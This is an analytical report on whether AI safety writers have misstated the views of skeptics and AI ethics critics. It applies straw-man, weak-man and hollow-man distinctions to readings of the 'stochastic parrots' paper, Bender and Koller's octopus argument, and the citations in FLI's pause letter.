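# How AI safety writers have misstated the views of skeptics and AI ethics critics

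## The camps, and what makes a summary a straw man

Writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often summarize their critics' views. Some critics have complained that these summaries misstate what they wrote. If they are right, the writers are refuting views their critics don't hold, which leaves the real disagreement unresolved.

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to arrive gradually. After looking at software that predicts crime, insurance losses and child abuse, they forecast that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Diffusion here means the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As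 Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The reply discusses the passage under the heading "That Advanced AI, Once It Exists, Will Be Slow To Diffuse", which omits the limit to high-consequence tasks.

The reply's heading omits the words "in high-consequence tasks", which turns a forecast about courts, hospitals and insurers into one about AI in general. That makes it a poor paraphrase of the original sentence, but a tolerable one of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis, because they do expect slow effects across the board. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that impacts "will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The reply also reprints the original passage at length, so its readers could compare the two.

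### Four groups

From here on, "AI safety writers" means authors who write mainly about catastrophic or existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) from advanced AI, along with the newsletters and forums close to them. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes from this side and sets out its basic case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The case is that it is possible to build machines vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, that such machines may not be far off, and that they may pursue their own goals at humanity's expense unless their makers align the machines' goals with human values.

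AI ethics critics study harms from AI that is already in use, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy, mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power, and they object to the focus on extinction. Many think this focus draws attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. Some also think the danger of extinction is imaginary; Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker calling it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The label does not cover researchers who study the same harms but don't object to work on extinction.

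Skeptics doubt that current methods will soon lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to catastrophe. Some expect technical progress to stall, others think "superintelligence" is a muddled idea, and others expect laws and institutions to slow AI down. Their worry is usually that bad forecasts will lead to bad policy.

Optimists expect powerful AI but argue from evidence that people will be able to control it. They worry that society will sacrifice a lot to guard against a danger that the evidence doesn't support. Häggström describes a related camp of "accelerationists", including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who fear above all that excessive caution will slow or halt progress. Accelerationism is a position on policy, but an optimist in the sense used here is defined by a view of the evidence and could still favor strict rules.

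These labels overlap, sometimes within one person. Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to mistake them for AI skeptics, and they put their expectations about AI's effect on jobs at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. Yet they also make a skeptic's claim, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and an optimist's claim, that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Häggström classes Melanie Mitchell as an AI ethicist and LeCun as an accelerationist, but they argued on the same side, as skeptics of existential risk, in a public debate in June 2023.

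The everyday names for the camps are also misleading. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which Luke Thorburn co-wrote, points out that some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. So "ethics" is a misleading name for the camp that rejects longtermism. "Safety" is misleading too if it refers only to extinction, since a biased system is a safety problem for the people it harms. The same piece lists questions that cut across the camps, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone's camp is therefore weak evidence of their view on any one of these questions.

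### Straw man, weak man and hollow man

A straw man is a misstated version of an opponent's view that is easier to refute than the view itself. In *The straw man fallacy* (1996), the philosopher Douglas Walton takes three conditions from a logic textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair: a writer attributes position Q to an opponent, the opponent actually holds a different position, R, and the writer criticizes Q as though the opponent held it. All three are required, so misquotation alone is not a straw man. Walton gives the example of people who cite Einstein's theory of relativity as proof that morality is relative. They misrepresent Einstein to support their own view, not to attack his, and Walton classes that as a separate error.

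Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) that the textbook definition was too narrow. As Brian Ribeiro explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), they distinguish misrepresenting the strength of an opponent's argument from misrepresenting the strength of the opposition as a whole by choosing a feeble opponent to answer. This selective kind is now usually called the weak man. Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), describe it alongside the hollow man, in which the writer invents a silly position and attributes it to a vaguely defined opponent, often with the phrase "some say".

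To see how they differ, suppose a doctor named Lind writes that today's chatbots make too many mistakes to give medical advice without supervision. She cites published error rates, the difficulty of holding anyone liable, and a story about a cousin who got bad advice.

- Straw man: "Lind believes that AI will never be useful in medicine." A list of useful medical AI follows.
- Weak man: A critic quotes the story about the cousin word for word, observes that one anecdote proves nothing, and treats the argument for supervision as finished.
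- Hollow man: "Some people think a computer can't tell a broken leg from a cold." The writer names nobody and leaves readers to assume that Lind's side is like this.

The weak man is the hardest to detect because every quotation in it may be accurate. It still gives the false impression that Lind had nothing better than the anecdote.

None of these moves is always a fallacy. A bad argument may be popular enough to deserve an answer, and a teacher may exaggerate a mistake to make a student notice it. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* treats the moves as fallacious when someone uses them to end a discussion too early and to make the other side look incompetent. An unnamed opponent may also be real. A blogger who answers a poor argument from social media has done nothing wrong unless they present it as the critics' best.

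Writers can distort a group's views in a subtler way, which Walton traces to the logician Augustus De Morgan in 1847. They take one premise from some members and another premise from other members, then attribute the combined conclusion to all of them. This is easy to do in the AI debate. An optimist holds that powerful AI is near but controllable, while a skeptic may hold that it would be very hard to control but is a long way off. A writer who groups both as "people who dismiss the risk" can combine the optimist's "near" with the skeptic's "hard to control" and claim that even the doubters concede the danger, though both reject that conclusion.

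### The test

Walton treats a speaker's exact words, read in context, as the final evidence of the speaker's position. This report therefore compares each summary with the original text, using five questions.

1. Is the scope the same? Scope means the systems, tasks and period that a claim is about. "Today's chatbots" are not "AI", and "this year" is not "ever". Walton notes that straw men often come from dropped qualifications, which make a moderate opponent look like an absolutist.
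2. Is the claim as strong as it was? "May fail", "fails", "cannot succeed" and "cannot succeed even in principle" are four different claims. One success is enough to refute "cannot succeed", and it leaves "may fail" untouched.
3. Are the premises and definitions still there? Narayanan and Kapoor complain that if a reader takes a statement without the premises and clarifications that led up to it, "it will seem like your opponent is clueless".
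4. Has the writer added a motive? A mild example is *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which puts the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay down mainly to people wanting it to be true. The post's author admits to the same wish. Even so, a comforting view can be correct, and the explanation is no evidence either way.
5. Would the refutation still work against the original text?

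The last question matters most. A loose summary does little harm if the argument against it also defeats the original, but dropping a single word can matter a great deal if the refutation depends on the omission. In the opening example the answer is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of programmers reported using AI to help them code. This is evidence against slow diffusion in general, but hardly against slow diffusion in high-consequence tasks. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which does bear on the narrower claim. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of doctors' AI use is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that in a 2024 survey only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. This part of the dispute is about how doctors use AI and doesn't depend on the wording of the heading.

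Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, start from the rule that an attack must address the standpoint the other party actually advanced. They add that an uncharitable reading is not a straw man if it is plausible in context. Walton sets a stricter rule for anyone judging a dispute from outside, who must give the speaker the benefit of the doubt if the speaker is not there to answer. These rules can conflict when a text supports both a generous and an unflattering reading. A summary that picks the unflattering one is probably better described as harsh than as false.

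People also tend to confuse three situations that should be judged differently. The first is a false summary, and only this can be a straw man. The second is a fair summary of a wrong claim. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple automated tools. If AI does outperform them, the prediction is wrong, but a writer who reported it accurately has not misrepresented anyone. The third is a fair summary of a stronger claim that the same critic made later. If Lind tells a newspaper next year that no chatbot will ever belong in a hospital, a writer may hold her to that, but may not attribute it to her original article. The date of each statement therefore matters. Walton allows speakers special authority over what they currently think, but they remain bound by what they said before.

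### Limits of the evidence

A critic's complaint of being misstated needs checking against the original, just as the summary does. The critic knows the original better than anyone, but also has a reason to remember it as more careful than it was. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls an argument that someone has improved in the retelling an "iron man". Its main example is the American congressman Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended him by arguing that tax rates fell over Reagan's presidency as a whole. That is a different and more defensible claim, and it made the interviewer look misinformed when she had been right. Similarly, a critic of AI safety writers, or the critic's supporters, can replace a rash sentence with a careful one and then accuse the summarizer of distortion. Where the record is too incomplete to settle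 the matter, Walton recommends a conditional verdict.

The cases are also not a representative sample, because each came to notice when somebody objected, and the objections that spread furthest come from people with an audience. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation. Distorted accounts of obscure authors will therefore mostly pass unnoticed. So will fair summaries, since hardly anyone writes a rebuttal to them. Documented cases can establish that a misstatement happened and what kind it was, but not how common such misstatements are.

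They also cannot show that AI safety writers misstate opponents more often than the reverse. Opponents have been accused of misstatement too. Häggström accuses the AI ethics critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres of cutting the last fourteen words from a statement by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had called the prospect of AI replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but in the missing words he acknowledged that both are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström calls the cut "malicious", but the omission alone cannot establish the motive.

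A count of misstatements would help, because a collection of complaints cannot show how often they occur. Despite his title, Ribeiro asks whether ordinary philosophy teaching can amount to the selective kind of straw man, not how often it does. Häggström and *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* both describe the quarrel over AI without counting misstatements on either side.

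## "Stochastic parrots": from a paper on harms to a hypothesis about what AI cannot do

"Stochastic parrots", the best-known phrase in the quarrel, comes from a paper about harm. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. These programs learn to predict missing or upcoming words from large amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them. The linguist Emily Bender shared first authorship with Timnit Gebru. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who is not the Melanie Mitchell of the 2023 debate. Several AI safety writers have since treated the phrase as a hypothesis about what AI cannot do and answered it with examples of what AI now does. Whether they are attacking a straw man depends on how much of that hypothesis was in the paper.

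### The case against ever larger models

Bender and colleagues start with the carbon emissions and expense of training large models. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The same researchers estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. The people harmed by the emissions are often not the ones who benefit from the models. Bender and colleagues point out that the Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, and that nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

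They then argue that a huge sample of the internet is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which probably also removed a lot of writing by and for LGBTQ people. Models trained on what remains reproduce its prejudices. BERT, a Google model, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, for example. Bender and colleagues propose collecting only as much data as a team can afford to document.

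They also thought the field was wasting effort. Language models were setting records on tests of language understanding, but they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and cited experiments as proof. In one experiment of this kind, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument, but it was relying on giveaway words. Its score fell to chance when the experimenters added examples that negated one part of the original arguments.

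The part of "Stochastic Parrots" most relevant to this dispute is about fluency. People make sense of text by imagining someone who meant something by it, even when a machine wrote it. Bender and colleagues feared that students would hand in machine-written term papers and that extremists would fill message boards with posts from invented sympathizers. They also recount that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Gebru told The Markup that the translation read so smoothly that there was no sign of a mistake.

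They introduce the phrase during this discussion, on the eighth of fourteen pages. They write that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Apart from the title and one heading, the phrase appears only twice. Gebru credits Bender with the phrase, and Bender traces it partly to an email about "randomized parrots" from Stuart Russell, a leading safety researcher.

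Early readers took the paper to be about harm. The announcement from Bender's university, UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), led with racism and environmental damage. Most of the early headlines on Bender's list of selected press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, concern risks, bias and Gebru's exit from Google. The first English headline there to use the phrase dates from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Journalists outside the safety camp also simplified the paper. TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, a profile of the co-author, says the paper argued that "AIs like ChatGPT" are little more than high-powered autocomplete, though ChatGPT did not exist when the paper appeared. The profile does also mention social inequality.

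### Why text alone was supposed to fall short

The 2021 paper only briefly covers why language models lack meaning, because Bender had already made that case in full with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a guide to the debate, traces their argument back to a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth.
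2. Meaning is the link between a form and what a speaker wants to achieve with it, which they call communicative intent. They write it as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that it can serve. "Open the window!" is an e, and getting somebody to open the window is its i.
3. To understand e is to recover i from it. The intent always concerns something outside language, whether a window, a bank account or an imaginary world.
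4. A language model, on their definition, trains only on predicting strings of text. Its data contain expressions but no intents.
5. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out how they pair with intents. So training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may well be satisfied, because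 A does all the work of making sense of the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller give a second example, from programming. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but the data doesn't include what any program does when it runs. The model is then asked to execute a program. They admit that this test is ridiculous, and argue that it is ridiculous because of what the training data left out.

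Bender and Koller state limits to their argument. More text would not help the octopus, since the amount of form "is not relevant to our point". But a model could conceivably learn meaning from text paired with photographs, or with signs of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that the extra data reflect what speakers intend. They accept that Java code with unit tests (small checks that pair an input with the correct output) offers partial grounding, provided the learner can recognize the tests. They exempt systems that train further on reading comprehension. They also say that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it.

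In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the critic Gyges quotes both papers and objects that the argument is circular. If meaning requires something outside language, and the data are all language, the conclusion follows without anyone examining a model. On other theories, meaning consists partly in how people use words, and text contains plenty of evidence about that. Most people who know what habeas corpus is learned it through language, not by being detained. Bender and Koller had anticipated the complaint about their definition, and they reply that a theory that ignores what speakers are trying to do leaves out a core function of language.

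Gyges is mostly right about the definition, but the article also contains forecasts. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that the octopus's messages would eventually diverge from those of someone who understood. Observation could prove these predictions false. Elsewhere they write that if translation programs trained on separate collections of text in two languages became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their theory. But they then protect the theory by suggesting that accurate translation may not require understanding. The article therefore supports both a reading in which success by machines counts against the theory and one in which it doesn't.

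### Summaries from the safety side

Dan Kagan-Kans calls the idea the "stochastic parrots" hypothesis in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026. He mainly criticizes what he calls the autocomplete view, the belief that language models produce likely sequences of words with no idea of what the words refer to. He quotes it from four left-wing magazines and from the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program", and names Bender as the person probably most responsible for it. When he introduces the 2021 paper, he mentions its authors, its image of a talking bird and its roughly 8,000 citations, but not its arguments about cost, data or bias.

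Kagan-Kans quotes people who hold the autocomplete view, so it is not a hollow man. He also calls it a "popular adaptation" of academic work, so readers can tell that the academics may have said something different. He quotes Bender's "in principle" sentence but doesn't name the 2020 article it comes from. He infers that no improvement in language models could change her claim, which he calls closer to a philosophical definition than to an empirical description.

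Calling it a definition is fair, and Gyges says roughly the same at greater length. The inference about improvement goes too far. It holds for improvement that comes from more text, but not for improvement that comes from pairing text with pictures or with the results of running code, because Bender and Koller said that such data might supply meaning. Kagan-Kans also describes the claim as being about "disembodied" machines, but a model doesn't need a body to learn from captioned photographs. He keeps Bender and Koller's conclusion but omits this exception, which makes Bender look more dogmatic than her article does, although he adds that she has shown little sign of changing her mind as the models improved.

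In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper answers a different opponent, Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Piper explains how companies make a chatbot. They first train a base model, which only continues text. She installed one, GPT-2, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued as if this were the middle of a sentence, and made up a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced prose about a Mrs. Taylor. Companies then train the model to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers they prefer, such as accurate ones. Piper says that "stochastic parrot" described the base model, at a time when fine-tuning (further training for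 particular tasks) was "in its infancy".

Her history is half right. Bender and colleagues mention fine-tuning in their abstract, as the method researchers were already using to set records. They don't discuss training a model to follow instructions or to earn good ratings, which is the training Piper has in mind. One of her readers objected that a finished chatbot is still a next-token predictor (a token is a word or part of a word). That is true of how it produces text, since it draws each token in turn from a set of probabilities. But the later training changes what those probabilities reflect. In a base model they reflect what people tend to write next, and in a chatbot they also reflect which answers its developers rewarded.

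Piper's argument works well against Harper and against anyone who thinks that a chatbot merely continues text. It is weaker against the 2021 paper, which has a footnote distinguishing communicative intent from steering a model toward certain topics or styles. According to the footnote, one way to tell them apart is whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Better training does not settle that, because a model could write a perfectly scanning poem about the president in 1880 without anyone being accountable for getting the president wrong.

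Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, took up the reader's objection in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people who say "just a stochastic parrot" confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but people doing a math problem aren't thinking about reproduction. According to a popular theory in neuroscience, the brain learns during a person's lifetime by predicting its next sensory input. Someone who can predict a tiger's pounce has learned something about tigers. Alexander thinks predicting words taught language models about the world in much the same way.

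This is a good reply to the inference "it predicts words, so it can't be thinking", but Bender and Koller never made that inference. Their complaint is about what the data contain, and Alexander's comparison may help them, because people perceive tigers while a model is trained only on sentences about tigers. He knows there is an argument about the difference between tokens and sense data, and he leaves it for a later piece. But he attributes the position to "the stochastic parrot people", names none of them and does not quote the paper. A reader who knew the paper only from his essay would think it had overlooked an elementary point about learning.

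Forum posts did better on this than the better-known essays. In 2023 Peigné and Feuillade--Montixi, in *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs*, challenged the idea for large language models (LLMs) at about the level of GPT-4. They define the hypothesis as the claim that such models don't truly comprehend language "despite their remarkable capabilities". This definition denies that the models understand language but accepts their abilities, so it stays close to the paper despite the word "hypothesis". Another post on the same forum, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, quotes the 2021 definition and credits the paper with important points about the dangers of early models. It treats the critique as refuted on some interpretations and sound on others, and says the confusion persists because nobody defined the critique clearly. That is a little unfair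 to Bender and Koller, who defined meaning with set notation, but the 2021 paper did not repeat their definition and most of its readers have probably never seen it.

### Bender's four corrections

Bender responded to common readings of the phrase in a Medium post in May 2026. She wrote that it is not about "AI", does not mean that a model is "just" a parrot, is not a hypothesis, and is not refuted by models' novel output. Mitchell had made a similar correction that March in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), explaining that people tend to infer intelligence from fluent language, an error that "the framing was designed to name". The 2021 text gives some support to all four of Bender's points, but it supports some better than others.

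**Not about "AI".** The paper supports her. It calls a language model a stochastic parrot, and uses the term "AI" a few times in passing, as in "green AI". A chess program or a system that reads X-rays is outside its scope, so a writer who reports the paper as saying that AI is a parrot has widened the claim.

It is less clear whether today's chatbots fall within the scope. In 2020 Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained *only* on predicting strings. In 2021 the definition became systems "trained on string prediction tasks", without the "only". A chatbot that learned from text first and from pictures, ratings and test results afterwards fits the later definition but not the earlier one, and the argument applies only to systems that fit the earlier one. Gyges argues that the phrase either covers only systems trained purely on text prediction, in which case it no longer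 describes the leading models, or covers the leading models too, in which case it needs an argument that neither paper gives. Gyges then claims that, by Bender and Koller's own standard, current models have access to meaning. That conclusion is premature, because "could conceivably learn" is weaker than "has learned". But the dilemma looks sound, and pointing out that the paper was not about "AI" doesn't resolve it.

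The sentence that defines "stochastic parrot" does not contain the word "just". The only other use of the phrase in the body of the paper also supports Bender. The authors discuss how to limit the harm from models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition, so parroting is only one of the uses a model can have. But the paper also says that models stitch text together "haphazardly" and "cheat" their way through tests, which belittles them much as "just" would.

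The press also presented Bender as saying it. Her *Media* page lists a 2023 interview in La Repubblica whose headline quotes her, in Italian, as calling ChatGPT only a parrot, and a 2025 interview with the Swiss broadcaster RTS whose headline, also in quotation marks, calls AI a stochastic parrot with no capacity for reasoning. Editors write headlines, and both may be loose translations, so they are weak evidence of her exact words. Still, she lists them without a correction, even though she comments on a film on the same page, calling it terrible. Readers could have picked up the words "AI" and "just" from the press rather than from safety writers.

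Bender is right in one sense that "stochastic parrots" is not a hypothesis, because a nickname is neither true nor false. Eryk Salvaggio, who defends the paper in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, reads the phrase as a description of what people can reliably infer from a model's output, not as a verdict on what the model can do. But the paper attaches claims to the nickname that evidence can test. Its introduction says that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which is a prediction if it excludes any task and is otherwise empty. The paper also presents the absence of understanding as something that experiments "can" show, so Bender can't easily object when other people run experiments. Safety writers who say "hypothesis" are using a label she rejects for claims that she and her co-authors did make.

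New sentences alone don't refute the "stochastic parrots" claim, because stitching pieces together can produce combinations that nobody has written before. Bender and Koller allowed that the octopus could produce new sentences of the kind B used to write. But they also argued that people always have new things to talk about, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies to keep up. If a model keeps giving sensible answers to unfamiliar problems without having memorized them, that is evidence against this part of their case. Either the model has learned some meaning, or it can keep answering sensibly without any for much longer than they expected.

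### Whether models contain a model of the world

One statement in the 2021 paper is hard to read as anything but a factual claim. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", in an intention to communicate or in a picture of what the reader is thinking. They said it can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that a model has intentions, but it gives little reason to doubt that a model could piece together facts about the world from what people have written.

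Researchers can check by looking inside models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, who compared networks trained only on text with networks trained on images. The two kinds of network had similar internal representations, and the similarity increased with network size.

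In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a 2025 study in which a team at Anthropic examined how its chatbot Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Claude tracks its position in the line with a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves. Alexander offers this as proof that a system shaped by word prediction doesn't have to work by looking up which word usually follows another.

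He is right about that, and the study is strong evidence against "haphazardly". It is weaker evidence for a model of the world, because the length of a line is a feature of form, and Bender and Koller never denied that models learn the structure of form. The Othello result is more relevant, since the moves are about the board and the model's output depends on it, but a game of Othello is a very small world. The resemblance between text and image networks suggests that the result extends further, though it does not prove that a model uses the shared structure when it writes. Together, these findings make the flat denial of "any model of the world" look wrong, even for models that learned from text alone. They don't establish how complete or reliable such world models are, and they provide no evidence about communicative intent.

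### What later results have overtaken

The claim that has aged worst came after the paper, in Bender's lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* at Harvey Mudd College on November 12, 2024. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told the audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. She did not think letting the model look up good sources first would help.

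Taken literally, this is false. Piper describes asking Claude to fix a crash in a video game that it was modifying for her. Claude found the latest screenshot on her computer, read the error message in it, worked out the cause and changed the code, and the game then ran. A job like this takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. A device that was right half the time would get through twenty steps in a row about once in a million attempts. On a kinder reading, "by chance" means that nothing in the system steers it toward the truth, so a right answer is like the right time on a stopped clock. That describes a base model fairly well, but not a chatbot whose developers have rewarded accurate answers, however imperfectly. Safety writers may hold Bender to this remark, as long as they don't attribute it to the 2021 paper, which makes no claim that strong. Neither Piper nor Alexander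 quotes the remark, though it would have been an easier target for both.

Progress has also made the popular version that Kagan-Kans collected out of date. It held that a language model is a word-guessing program and therefore of little use. The description may be accurate as far as it goes, but the conclusion never followed from it, and AI agents now do long and complicated jobs with little supervision. The 2021 paper's doubts about research effort have dated in a similar way. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models were leading the field "down the garden path", away from general language understanding, and clearly implied that they were. But if the goal was machines that handle language well enough to do skilled work, research on language models led to them.

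Bender and Koller's predictions are harder to judge, because the leading models are no longer the kind of system they wrote about. Gyges's best example is an early version of GPT-4, which had supposedly learned from text alone. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid to support the laptop. Bender and Koller had predicted that their octopus would fail at this kind of task. They had also said that the amount of text made no difference, which rules out the defense that GPT-4 had read much of what people have written about such objects, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting.

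If people who claim that models lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense conclude, whenever a machine succeeds at a task, that the task never required understanding, then no result of this kind can refute their claim. But they also can't use it to predict what AI will fail to do.

The paper's warnings about harm apply even to competent models, and several depend on that competence. Gyges points out that nobody would worry about machine-written term papers if they were bad. A mistranslation also does more damage when the text around it reads well. Examples of what Claude can do therefore do not answer these warnings, which were the part of the paper its first readers noticed most. The essays by Piper and Alexander offer no reply on bias, documentation or who pays for the electricity, because neither mentions that the paper raised these issues.

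## AI ethics critics cited for claims they reject, or reduced to one complaint

The warnings about harm in "Stochastic Parrots" led to a second dispute, this time over a footnote. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote lists twelve works in support. The list is alphabetical, so "Stochastic Parrots" comes first, followed by *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

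The researchers objected within days that FLI had cited their paper in support of a claim they reject. Other AI safety writers have reduced the AI ethics critique to a single complaint, usually that talk of extinction is a distraction.

### The footnote and the paper

Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 about language models that they believed understood nothing. They attributed much of the danger they described to people mistaking fluent text for the work of a mind. FLI's sentence is about systems with intelligence rivaling that of humans, so it differs in scope and implies a different cause of harm.

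According to ForkLog, Timnit Gebru wrote on March 30, 2023 that the paper had warned about the harm people do by "CLAIMING that LLMs have 'human-competitive intelligence'", and that FLI had basically said the opposite while citing it. "Opposite" accurately describes their reasons for concern but overstates the difference in their conclusions, since FLI and the paper both warn that AI can do serious damage.

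The footnote has a decent defense. FLI cited other sources for its later statement that current systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", namely OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper about "sparks" of general intelligence in that model. The opening sentence, which cites "Stochastic Parrots", could therefore mean only that a system can be dangerous if it rivals humans. "Stochastic Parrots" also documents serious risks from large models. Gebru told The Markup that coherent text at scale could intensify misinformation and radicalization, and FLI asked in its letter whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". A model that writes as smoothly as a person is human-competitive in at least that respect, and the paper's warning depends on that fluency.

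This defense would justify citing the paper for a sentence like "large language models can do serious harm to society". It doesn't justify the sentence FLI wrote, because the paper's authors denied that these models had intelligence. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also set a stricter standard than this defense does. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The citation fails that standard, because nothing in the paper endorses FLI's sentence and the paper's authors rejected it as soon as they saw it.

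Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work FLI also cited, had a similar complaint. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could make existential threats worse by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. FLI's own note lists the paper under a title that begins "Current and near-term AI". "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Dori-Hacohen does write about existential risk, so her complaint was about the letter's phrase "human-competitive intelligence" and not just part of the quarrel between AI safety writers and AI ethics critics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also cited, stood by the letter.

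FLI's footnote makes the same kind of error as citing Einstein in support of moral relativism. It is not a straw man, because FLI was citing the paper as support rather than attacking it.

### What the authors wanted instead of a pause

On March 31 the four authors replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeats their list of present dangers: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

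Their main objection was about responsibility. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they argued that inflating what machines can do leads people to trust chatbots too much and "misattributes agency". They added, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." FLI had written of "powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could control. In their view, that phrase makes a company's decision sound like something the machine did.

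Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Instead of a pause, they wanted regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

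These two remedies are very different. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that a pause would not restrict systems already on the market, so every product the authors were complaining about could have kept running throughout the six months.

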